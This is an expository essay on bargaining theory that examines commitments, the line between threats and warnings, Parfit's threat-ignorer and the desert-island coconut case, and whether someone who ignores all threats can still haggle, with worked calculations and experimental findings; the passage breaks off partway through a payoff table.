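# Committing to ignore threats in bargaining, and the regress of commitments about commitments

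## Bargaining, threats and commitments: the basic ideas

Bargaining takes place when two parties would both gain from an agreement but want different terms. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have worked on it since the middle of the twentieth century. Much of their work concerns what a party can get by threatening to wreck the deal, and by committing itself so that it would have to carry out the threat. One proposal is to become known as someone who never yields to threats, since nobody gains by threatening a person who will not respond. But ordinary haggling is full of statements that look like threats. A seller who says "I won't sell for less than 15" is telling the buyer that she will refuse any lower price, even one that might have suited them both.

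### A sale, and $10 to divide

Suppose a seller will accept any price above $10 for an object, and a buyer will pay any price below $20. At a price of $13, the seller is $3 better off than without a sale and the buyer is $7 better off. At $18, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $2. The two gains always add up to $10. This total is the surplus, which is what two parties together gain by agreeing. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. Here it is a gain of zero for each, since the seller keeps the object and the buyer keeps the money.

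Even if each party knows the other's limit, the price isn't settled. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that at any price in the range, at least one party would have backed down further rather than lose the deal, and the other party knows this. Whatever price either holds out for, the buyer knows that the seller would take $12, and the seller knows that the buyer would pay $17. Each concedes only if they believe the other won't, and that belief depends on a guess about what the other expects them to do.

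The ultimatum game reduces haggling to a single offer. One player, the proposer, offers a division of $10 in whole dollars. The other, the responder, either accepts, and they divide the money that way, or rejects, and both get nothing. They play only once. The game is very close to the sale, since the surplus is again $10 and the disagreement point is zero for each player. A seller who can name one final price, and names $19, is in effect proposing to keep $9 of the surplus and leave the buyer $1.

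### Why the responder takes $1

A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the most, taking the other's choice or policy as fixed. A strategy is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation the player might face. The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of one strategy for each player, where each strategy maximises that player's own expected payoff given what the others are going to do, so everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. The case for the concept is that if everyone believed any other prediction, at least one player would prefer to do something other than what was predicted.

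Nash equilibrium rules out surprisingly little in the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder plans to accept $5 or more and reject anything less. The proposer's best response is to offer exactly $5. Given that offer, no other plan would earn the responder more than $5, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to $1, $3 or $8. In each of these equilibria, the responder's plan to reject low offers costs her nothing, because the proposer never makes a low offer for her to reject.

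Subgame perfection is a stricter requirement. The players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could begin from some point on, including the parts that play never reaches. In a short game one can find such strategies by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first:

1. The responder moves last. Facing an offer of $1, she can have $1 by accepting or nothing by rejecting. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts. The same comparison leads her to accept every larger offer.
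2. The proposer can work this out too. He has no reason to offer more than $1, so he offers $1 and keeps $9. (If he expects her to accept even when she gains nothing by it, he offers zero.)

Now suppose the responder announces beforehand, "I will reject less than $5," and the proposer offers $1 anyway. By the time she decides, he has already made the offer, so rejecting it would cost her a dollar without changing what he did. Her announcement is not credible because she would not want to carry it out when the time came, and he knows it. This reasoning assumes that both players want only money and know this about each other. People in experiments often reject low offers, so it does not describe how humans behave.

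Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), credits him with formalising Schelling's ideas about credible threats and about limiting one's own options. Myerson also traces the concept to Schelling. He notes that before Schelling, the usual cooperative approach to game theory had assumed away the problem of how people commit to promises or threats.

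### Gaining by giving up options

The responder is weak because she remains free to accept, and she would do better if she could give up that freedom. Schelling built his essay on this observation, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In 1993, he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it at work.

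His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he really won't pay it. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and unless she is angry enough to refuse out of spite, she takes the money.

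The forfeit has to be big enough. If it were only $1,000, the buyer would still rather pay $17,000 than lose the house, and the seller would know it, so the bet would just make the house more expensive for him. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, makes the general point that a penalty too small to change the later choice is just a loss one inflicts on oneself. He also notes another weakness of the bet, which is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing.

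Real negotiators seldom place such bets, but they have other ways to commit themselves. A buyer can send an agent who isn't authorized to pay more than $16,000. Union officials who want a wage of $2 can stir up their members so much that the officials would lose their posts if they accepted less. A government can negotiate under a law that its legislature won't reconvene in time to change. In each case the negotiator gives up discretion in order to hold a position, and the other side has to be able to see this.

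If the responder has such a device, she gains the advantage in the ultimatum game. Suppose that before the proposer makes his offer, she binds herself to reject anything under $5, and he learns of it. Offering $1 would now get him nothing, while offering $5 gets him $5, so he offers $5 out of self-interest rather than fairness. If she had bound herself to reject anything under $9, he would have offered $9, because keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing.

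### Chicken, and what a commitment needs

Commitment is more complicated when both sides can bind themselves. The usual model is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with Ann's first and Bill's second.

| | Bill swerves | Bill goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

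If Bill is going to swerve, Ann's best response is to go straight, which gets her 1 rather than 0. If Bill is going straight, her best response is to swerve, which gets her −1 rather than −10. The same is true for Bill. So there are two Nash equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other. There is also an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with a probability of one in ten. They then crash once in every hundred meetings on average, and each averages −0.1, slightly worse than if both swerved.

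Myerson analyzes a game similar to Chicken. Two people each choose whether to claim an asset worth 99 or defer to the other, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each claims 99% of the time, they fight in about 98% of cases, and each gains nothing on average. In Myerson's view, a shared understanding of who owns the asset lets them avoid this outcome, because both then know which of the other two equilibria to expect, in each of which one person claims and the other defers.

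Commitment can also settle the matter. Suppose Ann speeds up until she can no longer stop or turn, and Bill sees it. This removes the top row of the table, so Bill now chooses between −1 and −10, and he swerves. Schelling compares this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns which party to an accident was last able to prevent it, as Bill is here.

Her manoeuvre can fail in several ways. If her brakes still work and Bill knows it, she has not bound herself, and he can wait for her to give way. If he is not looking, she has bound herself but given him no new reason to give way. If he has already done the same, her commitment comes too late and they crash. A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices, and it helps in bargaining only when the other side learns of it in time.

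Even when commitments are easy to make, their timing can prevent a deal. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Whoever first names a price with those words wins, because the other can only accept or refuse. But if a buyer and seller bargain by letter, a promise binds when it is signed and becomes known only when it arrives. The buyer may commit to $16,000 while the seller's letter, committing to $19,000, is already in the post. Both are then bound and there is no sale, although both would have preferred a sale at any of many prices.

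Even a commitment that meets every condition doesn't force the other party to yield. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling stresses that the outcome still depends on the second player, whom the first can't directly control. Ann wins because Bill takes her course as fixed and picks his best response to it. If Bill were going to drive straight regardless, her commitment would lead to a crash.

### Threats and warnings

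Ann's commitment is unconditional, because she goes straight whatever Bill does. The responder in the ultimatum game needs a conditional commitment, one that makes her action depend on what the other side does, such as accepting $5 but rejecting $1. If she bound herself to reject every offer, she would get nothing, and if she bound herself to accept every offer, the proposer could keep nearly everything. Schelling describes an unconditional commitment as fixing a course of action and a conditional one as fixing a course of reaction, and he speaks of a threat in the second case.

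As a working definition, a threat is an announcement that one will do something worse for both sides unless the other complies. This follows the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), who in *Reasons and Persons* contrasts a threat with a warning, where the announced action would be worse for the other side but not for the speaker. Schelling had already made nearly the same distinction by asking whether the speaker would want to carry out the action. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, since one would have good reason to call them, whereas telling him that one will shoot is a threat. Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere, and the choice matters a good deal.

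By the working definition, "I will reject less than $5" is a threat, because rejecting an offer of $1 costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9. The seller's "I won't sell for less than $15" is also a threat if the buyer's best offer is $14, because refusing it costs her a gain of $4 and him a gain of $6. But if a second buyer is ready to pay $15, the same words are a warning, because turning down $14 no longer costs her anything. Her disagreement point has risen from a gain of zero to a gain of $5, and the surplus that she and the first buyer can share has shrunk to $5. Anyone who wants to respond differently to threats and warnings therefore has to know what the speaker would do without a deal, which people in a negotiation tend to hide or misstate.

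A threat need not hurt the other side more than it hurts the person making it. Schelling argued this against R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had described a plausible threat, in an early textbook of game theory, as one of the form "this will hurt you more than it hurts me". Suppose the seller binds herself to refuse $18 and insist on $19. Carrying out the threat would cost her $8 and the buyer only $2. But if he believes her, he must choose between gaining $1 and gaining nothing, so he pays. Her potential loss matters only if there is a real chance that he won't give in. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so it can be tempting to threaten things that would be ruinous to do.

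Parfit calls someone a threat-fulfiller if he always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. For example, he might say that he will not co-operate in a joint venture unless he gets the largest share of the benefits. If his partners know he means it, and never do what is worse for themselves, they will give it to him. Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats even when this is worse for him, and to let everyone know it. But demanding the largest share of a joint gain is also an ordinary part of bargaining. If refusing to deal on poor terms counts as a threat, can an agent that ignores threats still make deals? And if one party can commit to ignoring the other's commitments, what happens when the other commits in advance to ignoring that commitment?

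## The case for never yielding to threats

Parfit's argument for becoming a threat-ignorer begins with people who can't deceive one another. He calls them transparent, and suggests that cheap and accurate lie detectors might make more people transparent. He also supposes that they are never self-denying: they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Such people have no defence against a threat-fulfiller, who could demand far more from them than the largest share of a joint venture. He could enslave them by threatening to destroy everyone, including himself.

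A transparent threat-ignorer has little to fear from someone who fulfils his threats even against his own interests but makes them only when he expects to benefit. He can see that she would refuse and that he would then carry out his threat and end up worse off, so he doesn't threaten her.

In an appendix, Parfit works out how much each disposition is worth. A threat-ignorer gains nothing if nobody else is a threat-fulfiller, and gains most if everybody else is. Even then, she only avoids a loss, so she ends up no better off than in a world without threats. Trustworthy people, by contrast, can make agreements that create new benefits for everyone involved.

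Ignoring threats can also hurt people who use threats only to defend themselves. The strong can exploit the weak with warnings, since they may be able to harm the weak without hurting themselves. If the weak have a weapon that would destroy both sides, they can protect themselves by becoming threat-fulfillers, but that protection disappears once the strong become threat-ignorers.

### The bomb and the coconut

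Parfit tests the argument with a story in two parts, "My Slavery" and "How I End My Slavery". Two transparent people share a desert island. One has become a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. He has to leave the slave's life worth living, or the slave would have no reason to give in. Killing the master wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless the master regularly dials a secret number.

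Suppose the slave can make himself a threat-ignorer, and the master can see that he has done so. The master's threats are now useless, so the slavery ends. The master might still make a new threat, but this would clearly be worse for him, so the slave takes only a small risk, which is well worth taking to escape a life of slavery. Parfit remarks that the master had foolishly not threatened to ignore this change in the slave.

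In the second part, by bad luck, the master briefly forgets that the other man now ignores threats, and says that he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the man has just picked. The man knows that the master always carries out his threats, but he refuses, and they both die.

Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to refuse the coconut. Refusing was disastrous for him and helped nobody. He acted on a disposition he had good reason to acquire, which Parfit calls being "rationally irrational". That might excuse him, but it doesn't make the act rational.

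The story is also meant to refute a principle Parfit labels (G2), which says that whenever it is rational to make oneself believe that some way of acting is rational, acting that way is rational. Parfit assumes that people might be able to become threat-ignorers only if they believed that ignoring threats is rational. In that case, the slave has good reason to make himself believe it, and (G2) would then imply that ignoring threats is rational. Parfit replies that a useful belief can still be false, and that this one is false when the master asks for the coconut.

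### Gauthier's defence of the refusal

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He was mainly interested in promises, and wanted to show that it is rational for people to keep them even when breaking them would benefit them more. He argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for a person to have. By the same reasoning, if becoming a threat-ignorer was the islander's best choice, he is right to refuse the coconut. Gauthier at first accepted this, writing "We are unmoved" in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*.

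Gauthier later changed his mind about the coconut. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, traces the changes and argues against each version. On the revised version, acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. The islander learns from the master's threat that acting on his disposition will get him killed, so he may rationally hand over the coconut.

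Parfit then supposes that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. His life has gone better on the whole because of the disposition, even if it kills him now, so on the revised view he should refuse. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed, and that he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. It is hard to see why he should keep to the disposition and die just because it once saved him.

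Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition benefit the person at the time of acting. But Parfit points out that this requirement would undermine Gauthier's defence of promises. Being trustworthy helps a person while she is negotiating an agreement. Later, if she could break her promise quickly and in secret, she would be better off without the disposition, and on the revised view she should then break the promise.

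Gauthier argued that making an exception for threats that would be disastrous to refuse might make the disposition to ignore threats less valuable beforehand. If the master knows about the exception, he only has to make his threats disastrous enough, which is easy for him because he has a bomb.

Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence. In 1984 he wrote that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, one can't consistently call the retaliation irrational, since the policy requires it. The philosopher David Lewis had denied this, holding that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit sides with Lewis, on the grounds that the intention is what deters an attacker, and retaliating after deterrence has failed is an unwelcome side effect of that intention.

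Parfit's clearest illustration is a case he had built on an idea of Schelling's. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does, so taking it is rational. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, even this act is rational, because it comes from a state that was good for the man to be in. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and the example seems to count heavily against judging every act by the disposition behind it.

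Gauthier's proposal is also hard to fit into game theory. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues that payoffs should reflect everything that matters to a player. If the islander would rather die than give in, the payoffs should include this, and refusing is his best response. Otherwise, refusing goes against his preferences. Beckmann concludes that the ways of making sense of Gauthier's idea either reduce to orthodox game theory or conflict with its assumptions.

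### Acting as one would have wanted to commit

A more recent defence of refusing to yield comes mostly from writers outside academic philosophy, who call their approach updateless. They hold that an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

Suppose a blackmailer knows an embarrassing secret about a woman and demands $100 to keep it. He is very good at predicting what people will do. Making the threat costs him a little, so he threatens only those he expects to pay. If she had bound herself in advance to refuse, he would almost certainly have left her alone. Nearly everyone agrees that she should have done this if she could. The updateless view adds that she should refuse even if she never bound herself. When the demand arrives, she believes the threat is real, but she doesn't base her policy on that fact. She follows the policy that would have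 been best from the start.

The updateless view goes further than Gauthier's. His arguments concern a disposition that someone has actually acquired, while the updateless view applies even to someone who never thought about blackmail until today. It also gives no special weight to discovering that the policy has turned out badly. If the islander's best policy, judged beforehand, was to refuse every threat despite a small risk that the master would forget this policy, then he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die.

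Critics object that refusing can't change what the master has already done. Defenders reply that a man who gives in once a threat is real has a policy of giving in, and a master who could see this would never have freed him. Both points are correct. The two sides mostly agree about which policy does best, but disagree about whether an act is rational because of its own effects or because it belongs to that policy. This disagreement matters to someone who already faces a threat and has made no commitment, but not to someone who can bind herself beforehand.

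### When refusing pays

Even from an updateless point of view, whether to refuse depends on how threateners behave. Consider first someone deciding whether to make a threat. He gains g if the victim yields, and loses k if she doesn't and he carries it out. Let y be the probability that she yields. If making the threat is free and he always carries it out after a refusal, threatening pays only if

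y × g > (1 − y) × k.

Equivalently, y must be greater than k / (g + k). With g = 30 and k = 10, the threshold is 10/40, so he threatens only if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 4 chance that she will yield. If carrying out the threat would cost him 90, he would need a chance of more than 3 in 4.

If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat (k = 0), any chance of success is enough reason to make it. The announcement is then a warning rather than a threat, and the target's reputation for ignoring threats gives the threatener no reason to stay quiet. Someone who threatens many people may also have a lower k than it seems, because punishing one victim can frighten the rest.

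Now take the victim's side. Let s be the share of the people she meets who would threaten her if they knew that she yields, and suppose that yielding costs her what it gains them. A policy of yielding then costs her s × g per meeting on average. Let r be the share who would threaten her regardless of her policy, and h the harm that she suffers when someone carries out a threat. A policy of ignoring threats costs her r × h, so ignoring is better when

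r × h < s × g.

With g = 30, h = 100 and s = 0.6, she loses 18 per meeting by yielding and 100 × r by ignoring threats, so ignoring them is better as long as r is below 0.18. If one person in ten threatens her regardless, she loses 10 per meeting by ignoring threats, which is 8 less than she would lose by yielding. If one in four does, she loses 25 and would have done better to yield.

A larger harm makes the case for ignoring threats much weaker. If h is 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring is the better policy only when r is below 0.018, or fewer than about one person in fifty. The case is stronger when the demand is larger, because yielding then means giving up more. This is why the argument looks so strong in "My Slavery", where yielding would take from the slave nearly everything that makes his life good, and the master almost never threatens a man he knows will refuse.

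Several kinds of people might make up r. Some threaten in anger without thinking about whether the threat will work. Some misjudge the victim or forget what they know about her, like the master who wanted the coconut. Others committed to threatening before they learned her policy. The calculation treats r as a fixed number, which is reasonable only if her choice to ignore threats doesn't lead more people to threaten her regardless.

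### When the threatener can't tell

The argument so far assumes that potential threateners know the victim's policy. In practice, as Parfit acknowledges, people are partly opaque, and this weakens the case for ignoring threats.

With the same numbers and r at 0.05, another 55% of the people she meets would threaten a yielder but not someone they recognised as a threat-ignorer. If they recognise her nine times in ten, 10.5% of the people she meets threaten her and she loses 10.5 per meeting, compared with 18 if she yielded. If they recognise her only half the time, 32.5% threaten her and she loses 32.5. With these numbers, ignoring threats is the better policy only if they recognise her at least 77% of the time.

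If threateners can't tell yielders from ignorers, they must rely on how common each type is. With g = 30 and k = 10, a threatener gains on average from threatening a stranger as long as more than a quarter of people yield. One person who secretly ignores threats doesn't change this, so she is threatened as often as everyone else and loses 60 per meeting, while a yielder loses 18. If more than three-quarters of people ignored threats, threateners would lose on average by threatening anyone, and yielders would be as safe as ignorers. An individual who can't show her disposition therefore has little reason to ignore threats, even though everyone would be safer if enough people did.

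She can try to prove herself by refusing threats when little is at stake, but this doesn't prove much. Parfit notes that people who aren't really threat-ignorers would also accept a small loss to look like one, so others may still doubt that she would refuse when a great deal was at stake. She would do best if others took her for a threat-ignorer but she still gave in to a serious threat. Gauthier faced the same problem with promises. His answer was that people are "translucent", meaning that they can't always conceal what they intend, so they do better to become what they want others to think they are. How well this answer works depends on how well others can read their intentions.

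### Do people carry out costly threats?

The calculation also assumes that a threatener always carries out his threat. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025 draft) tests how people behave when carrying out a threat costs them money. Its data come from 16 sessions with 294 participants at Virginia Tech, which *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) had already described.

The basic game resembles an ultimatum game with two possible offers. In one version, the proposer can share, which gives her $7 and the responder $13, or grab, which gives her $17 and the responder $3. If she grabs, the responder can accept the $3 or punish her by reducing both payments to zero. Across versions, punishing cost the responder between $1 and $5. Participants kept the same role for 20 rounds but met different partners, and the researchers paid them for one round chosen at random. In half the sessions,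 responders could send the proposer a message in their own words before the final decisions. In the simple version, they sent it before the proposer moved. In a longer version, they could send it only after she had first tried to grab.

Of the messages, 54% contained a threat to punish. In the simple version, proposers who received a threat shared 66% of the time, compared with 46% after other messages. When a proposer grabbed despite a threat, the responder punished her in 43% of cases (59 out of 137), compared with 18% after other messages (33 out of 187). In the longer version, responders punished 43% of grabs after threats and 23% after other messages.

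Responders carried out 43% of the threats that failed to deter, at a cost to themselves, although simple self-interest predicts that they would carry out none. The other 57% were bluffs. If responders had punished at the same rate however much punishing cost them, a proposer who cared only about money would have earned more on average by ignoring the threat in every version of the game. For example, when sharing would have paid her $9, grabbing would have paid $19 with a probability of 57%, or about $10.80 on average.

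Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the punishments by anger. In their model, people become frustrated when the best result they can still get is worse than they expected, and they want to hurt whoever is responsible. A responder who threatens, and thinks the proposer believes him, expects her to share. If she grabs anyway, his having made the threat makes him angrier than he would otherwise have been, and so more willing to give up $3 to punish her.

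However, the responders chose whether to threaten, so those who did may have been more inclined to punish from the start. The overall rate of punishment was also about the same with and without messages, at just over 30%. But more proposers shared when messages were possible, so the responders who got the chance to punish weren't a comparable group. The researchers therefore also asked responders how likely they were to punish. In the simple version, the average answer was 45% with messages and 38% without.

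Other experiments have had mixed results. In ultimatum games that Rachel Croson and colleagues ran in 2003, responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were more likely to reject low ones. But Dufwenberg and colleagues also describe a 2004 study by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson in which only one of the five people who had the chance to carry out a threat did so, though five cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

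These results do not directly test Parfit's claim that threateners would leave a known threat-ignorer alone, because proposers had no way to announce such a policy. The sums were also small, and someone who gives up $3 in anger might not give up his life. But the results do suggest how bluffing would change the earlier calculation. If threateners carried out 43% of their threats after a refusal, their expected loss from a refusal would fall from 10 to 4.3, and threatening would be worthwhile whenever the chance of yielding was above about 1 in 8. The victim would also lose less by refusing, so with s still at 0.6, ignoring threats would be the better policy for any r below about 0.42. But r would probably rise too, since a bluffer risks little by threatening someone who won't give in.

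## Why ignoring every threat prevents agreement in haggling and ultimatum games

The case for refusing threats is strongest when the threatener wants something the victim already has, such as her labour or her money. In a sale, neither side has the surplus yet, and each can only threaten to walk away. One argument concludes from this that someone who ignores threats could never trade at all. Suppose the seller will accept anything above $10, the buyer will pay anything below $20, and neither has anyone else to deal with.

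1. To insist on any price strictly between $10 and $20 is to threaten to give up a deal that would benefit both sides.
2. A threat-ignorer never responds to threats.
3. There is no sale unless one side accepts a price that the other insists on.
4. So a threat-ignorer never buys or sells anything.

Whether this works depends mostly on what it means to ignore a threat, but the claim that insisting on a price is a threat needs closer examination first.

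### Is insisting on a price a threat?

By the working definition, saying that you will refuse a worse price is a threat, unless the price you name is your actual limit. A seller who would lose money at $9 is giving a warning when she says she will refuse it. This gives hagglers a reason to present their prices as limits. A seller who says "I'd lose money below $15" is claiming to give a warning, and a buyer who doesn't know her limit can't tell whether the claim is true.

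In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Henry Ian Schiller finds the same thing in everyday conversation. Some friends are choosing between two films, and one whose choice has lost says, "I'm going home." If the others could keep him there by switching films, he is threatening them with something that nobody wants, himself included. If he has just remembered that he left the oven on, he is only making an announcement. People exploit this ambiguity because a threat that leaves out its condition is easy to deny later. Schiller suspects that such threats are far more common than open ones. Someone who ignored all of them would have trouble agreeing on a film with friends, and even more trouble agreeing on a price.

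The claim that every sale needs someone to accept a price the other insists on is weaker. The seller can ask, "Would $15 suit you?" and the buyer can say yes, without either insisting on a price. So a strict threat-ignorer can trade with people who make offers and never insist on them. It's not clear how much this helps her, though, because a buyer who offers $14 and simply waits may be doing exactly what he would otherwise have threatened to do.

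### Three ways to ignore a threat

Parfit's islander can ignore the demand for his coconut by refusing what the master wants, sticking to his own plans, or behaving as if the master hadn't spoken. He keeps the coconut in each case, but in a sale these three policies have different results.

Suppose the seller refuses whatever the other side demands under threat. She would have accepted $14, but the buyer says, "I won't pay more than $17." She now refuses every price up to $17, so if he means what he said, there is no sale. The same thing happens whenever the buyer insists on any terms, even ones that would have left her with most of the surplus. But it's odd to call this ignoring him, because his statement changed what she did. If he had offered $14 without it, she would have sold.

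The seller could instead set a price and let nothing the buyer says change it. If her price is $16, she sells to a buyer who won't go above $17 but not to one who won't go above $14. This policy is coherent and still allows some sales. But by refusing $14, she is holding firm on a price, which she ignores when buyers do it.

Acting as if the buyer hadn't made the threat is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by ignoring it. But this doesn't determine what the seller should do unless she has already decided which prices she would accept. Suppose she had decided to accept anything above $10. The buyer says, "I won't pay more than $11," and holds out $11. She disregards the words and accepts the offer. They have a deal, so the argument's conclusion is false here. But he gets $9 of the $10 surplus, just as if she had given in, and he could have got the same by making the offer without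 the threat. If she had instead decided to accept nothing below $16, she would behave exactly like the seller who holds her price.

A more flexible seller might try to guess the most the buyer would pay and ask for that. If she acts as if she hadn't heard his threats, she has to guess without the most relevant thing he has told her. *Taboo "equilibrium"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes bargaining in which each party credibly reports its demands and what it would do if bargaining failed. A seller who disregards every statement about walking away loses the second kind of information, including any honest statement of the buyer's limit.

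The other side's reaction may also depend on how one ignores its threats. In *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online discussion of Schelling's book, one commenter recalls that ignoring someone's threats only led to escalation. The commenter instead succeeded by becoming hard to reach, blocking calls and email and staying away from home, and by pretending not to have received any messages that still got through. This is one person's experience, and a haggler would find the approach hard to copy, because someone who can't receive threats usually can't receive offers either.

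### Who can trade with a threat-ignorer?

The table shows how a seller who holds out for at least $16 does against four different buyers.

| Buyer | Result | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-responder, who takes her price as fixed | Sale at $16 | $6 | $4 |
| Threat-ignorer who holds to at most $14 | No sale | $0 | $0 |
| Threat-fulfiller who has already said he will pay at most $14 | No sale | $0 | $0 |
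| Threat-ignorer who holds to at most $17 | Sale at $16 to $17 | $6 to $7 | $3 to $4 |

Ignoring threats works very well against the best-responder, and would have worked even if the threat-ignorer had held out for $19. A lone threat-ignorer among best-responders can therefore trade with all of them on her own terms.

The buyer, a threat-fulfiller, walks away because he always carries out his threats, and the seller lets him go because she ignores threats. On Parfit's island, the threat-ignorer kept a coconut and the threat-fulfiller set off a bomb, so it was easy to tell them apart. In a sale, an onlooker would see no difference, because both turn down a price that would have benefited them. If this buyer threatens only when he expects to gain by it, and had seen beforehand that the seller wouldn't move, he would have kept quiet and paid $16.

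When a buyer and a seller both ignore threats, whether they can trade depends on the price limits they set. If both consider $15 the right price, they trade at $15. If each picked a limit at random from the nine whole-dollar prices between $11 and $19, the seller's minimum would be no higher than the buyer's maximum in 45 of the 81 combinations, so they could trade a little more than half the time. But if each insists on at least $6 of the surplus, they never trade.

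So the argument holds when the seller's lowest price is above the buyer's highest price and neither will change their limit because of what the other does. A threat-ignorer who holds her price guarantees only that she won't move. The two can still agree if their limits are compatible or the other side gives way.

DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a bargainer who commits to a demand can't count on the other party to give way. The essay is about advanced AI systems, but its reasoning applies to any two bargainers. Her commitment works if he chooses a best response to it. But she is refusing to choose her own policy in response to his, to avoid being exploited, and she shouldn't be very confident that he won't reason the same way. If neither takes account of the other's demand, they are back in a game of Chicken in which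 both choose simultaneously.

A small calculation shows how tempting it can be to hold firm in that game. Suppose each side either insists on $d of the $10 surplus, where d is more than 5, or stays flexible. Two flexible bargainers get $5 each. A flexible bargainer who meets an insistent one gives way and gets $(10 − d), and two insistent ones get nothing. If p is the probability that the other side is flexible, insisting pays better on average when

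d × p > 5 × p + (10 − d) × (1 − p),

which simplifies to p > (10 − d) / 5. If the demand is for $6, a bargainer should insist only if she is more than 80% sure that the other side is flexible. If it is for $9, she needs to be only 20% sure, because giving way to someone who demands $9 would leave her with just $1 anyway. Bolder demands on both sides therefore make it more attractive to hold firm, and collisions become more frequent. In the equilibrium where both randomise, two demands for $6 collide 4% of the time, and two demands for $9 collide 64% of the time.

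### Ignoring threats as the proposer

In the ultimatum game, the proposer and the responder can't hold out in the same way, because the proposer makes an offer and the responder can only accept or reject it.

Suppose the responder announces that she will reject anything less than $5, and the proposer acts as if she had said nothing. He then makes whatever offer he would have made otherwise. If he had reasoned by backward induction, he offers $1. He keeps $9 if she was bluffing and gets nothing if she wasn't, whereas an offer of $5 would have given him a certain $5. Let q be the probability that she carries out her threat. On average, ignoring it is better for him when

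9 × (1 − q) > 5,

or when q is below 4/9, about 44%. In the experiments by Dufwenberg and colleagues, responders carried out 43% of the threats that had failed to deter, which is almost exactly the break-even point. But the payoffs there were different, and a responder who gives up only $1 to punish an insulting offer may be readier to do it.

If the proposer was already planning to offer $5, the responder's threat to reject anything less changes nothing, and they have a deal. He would do worse if he refused every demand backed by a threat. He would then cut his offer to $4 because she had demanded $5, and get nothing if she carried out her threat.

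A responder who cares only about money, and knows beforehand that the proposer ignores announcements, has no reason to commit to a minimum, so she takes the $1. As in the sale, a proposer who ignores threats does very well against someone who adjusts to him, but gets nothing from someone who has already committed to a minimum above his offer.

### Is a low offer a threat?

A responder who ignores threats may have no threat to ignore in an ultimatum game. If she rejects the proposer's offer of $1, neither player gets any money under the rules, and the proposer has no further choice to make. Schiller gives the basic form of a conditional threat as "If you φ, then I will ψ", where ψ is something that the speaker will do. The proposer's offer doesn't fit this form because he has nothing left to do after making it. It doesn't meet the working definition of a threat either, since he hasn't announced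 anything that he will do.

If a low offer is not a threat, ignoring threats does not protect the responder from it. She takes the dollar, just like a responder who gives in to every threat. To get more, she needs a separate policy about which offers to accept.

There is a good case for treating the low offer as a threat anyway. A seller who names $19 as her final price gives the buyer the same choice that the proposer gives the responder. The only difference is that the seller ends the negotiation herself, while a rule ends it for the proposer, who knew about that rule when he chose to offer $1 instead of $5. It seems strange that a person's defence against exploitation should depend on whether the other party or a rule ends the negotiation when the payoffs are identical.

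But the same reasoning makes offers of $5 and $9 threats too, since they also leave the responder to choose between taking the offer and getting nothing. If she refuses all threats, she rejects every offer and always gets nothing. To avoid this, she has to treat some take-it-or-leave-it offers differently from others, perhaps by asking whether they are fair.

### Is "I ignore all threats" itself a threat?

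Suppose the responder sets a minimum of $5 and announces it. The proposer can now accuse her of making a threat. The same accusation applies to Parfit's islander. When he tells the master that he will ignore all threats, he is in effect saying, "If you threaten me, I will refuse, and we will both die." This fits the working definition of a threat, since refusing would be worse for both of them than handing over the coconut, and he says it to change what the master does. If the master also ignores all threats, he should ignore this one and carry on as before.

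The table uses the numbers from the earlier calculation, with the target's payoff first, to show how far the symmetry goes.

| | Threatener threatens everyone | Threatener threatens only people who yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Target refuses** | −100, −10 | 0, 0 |
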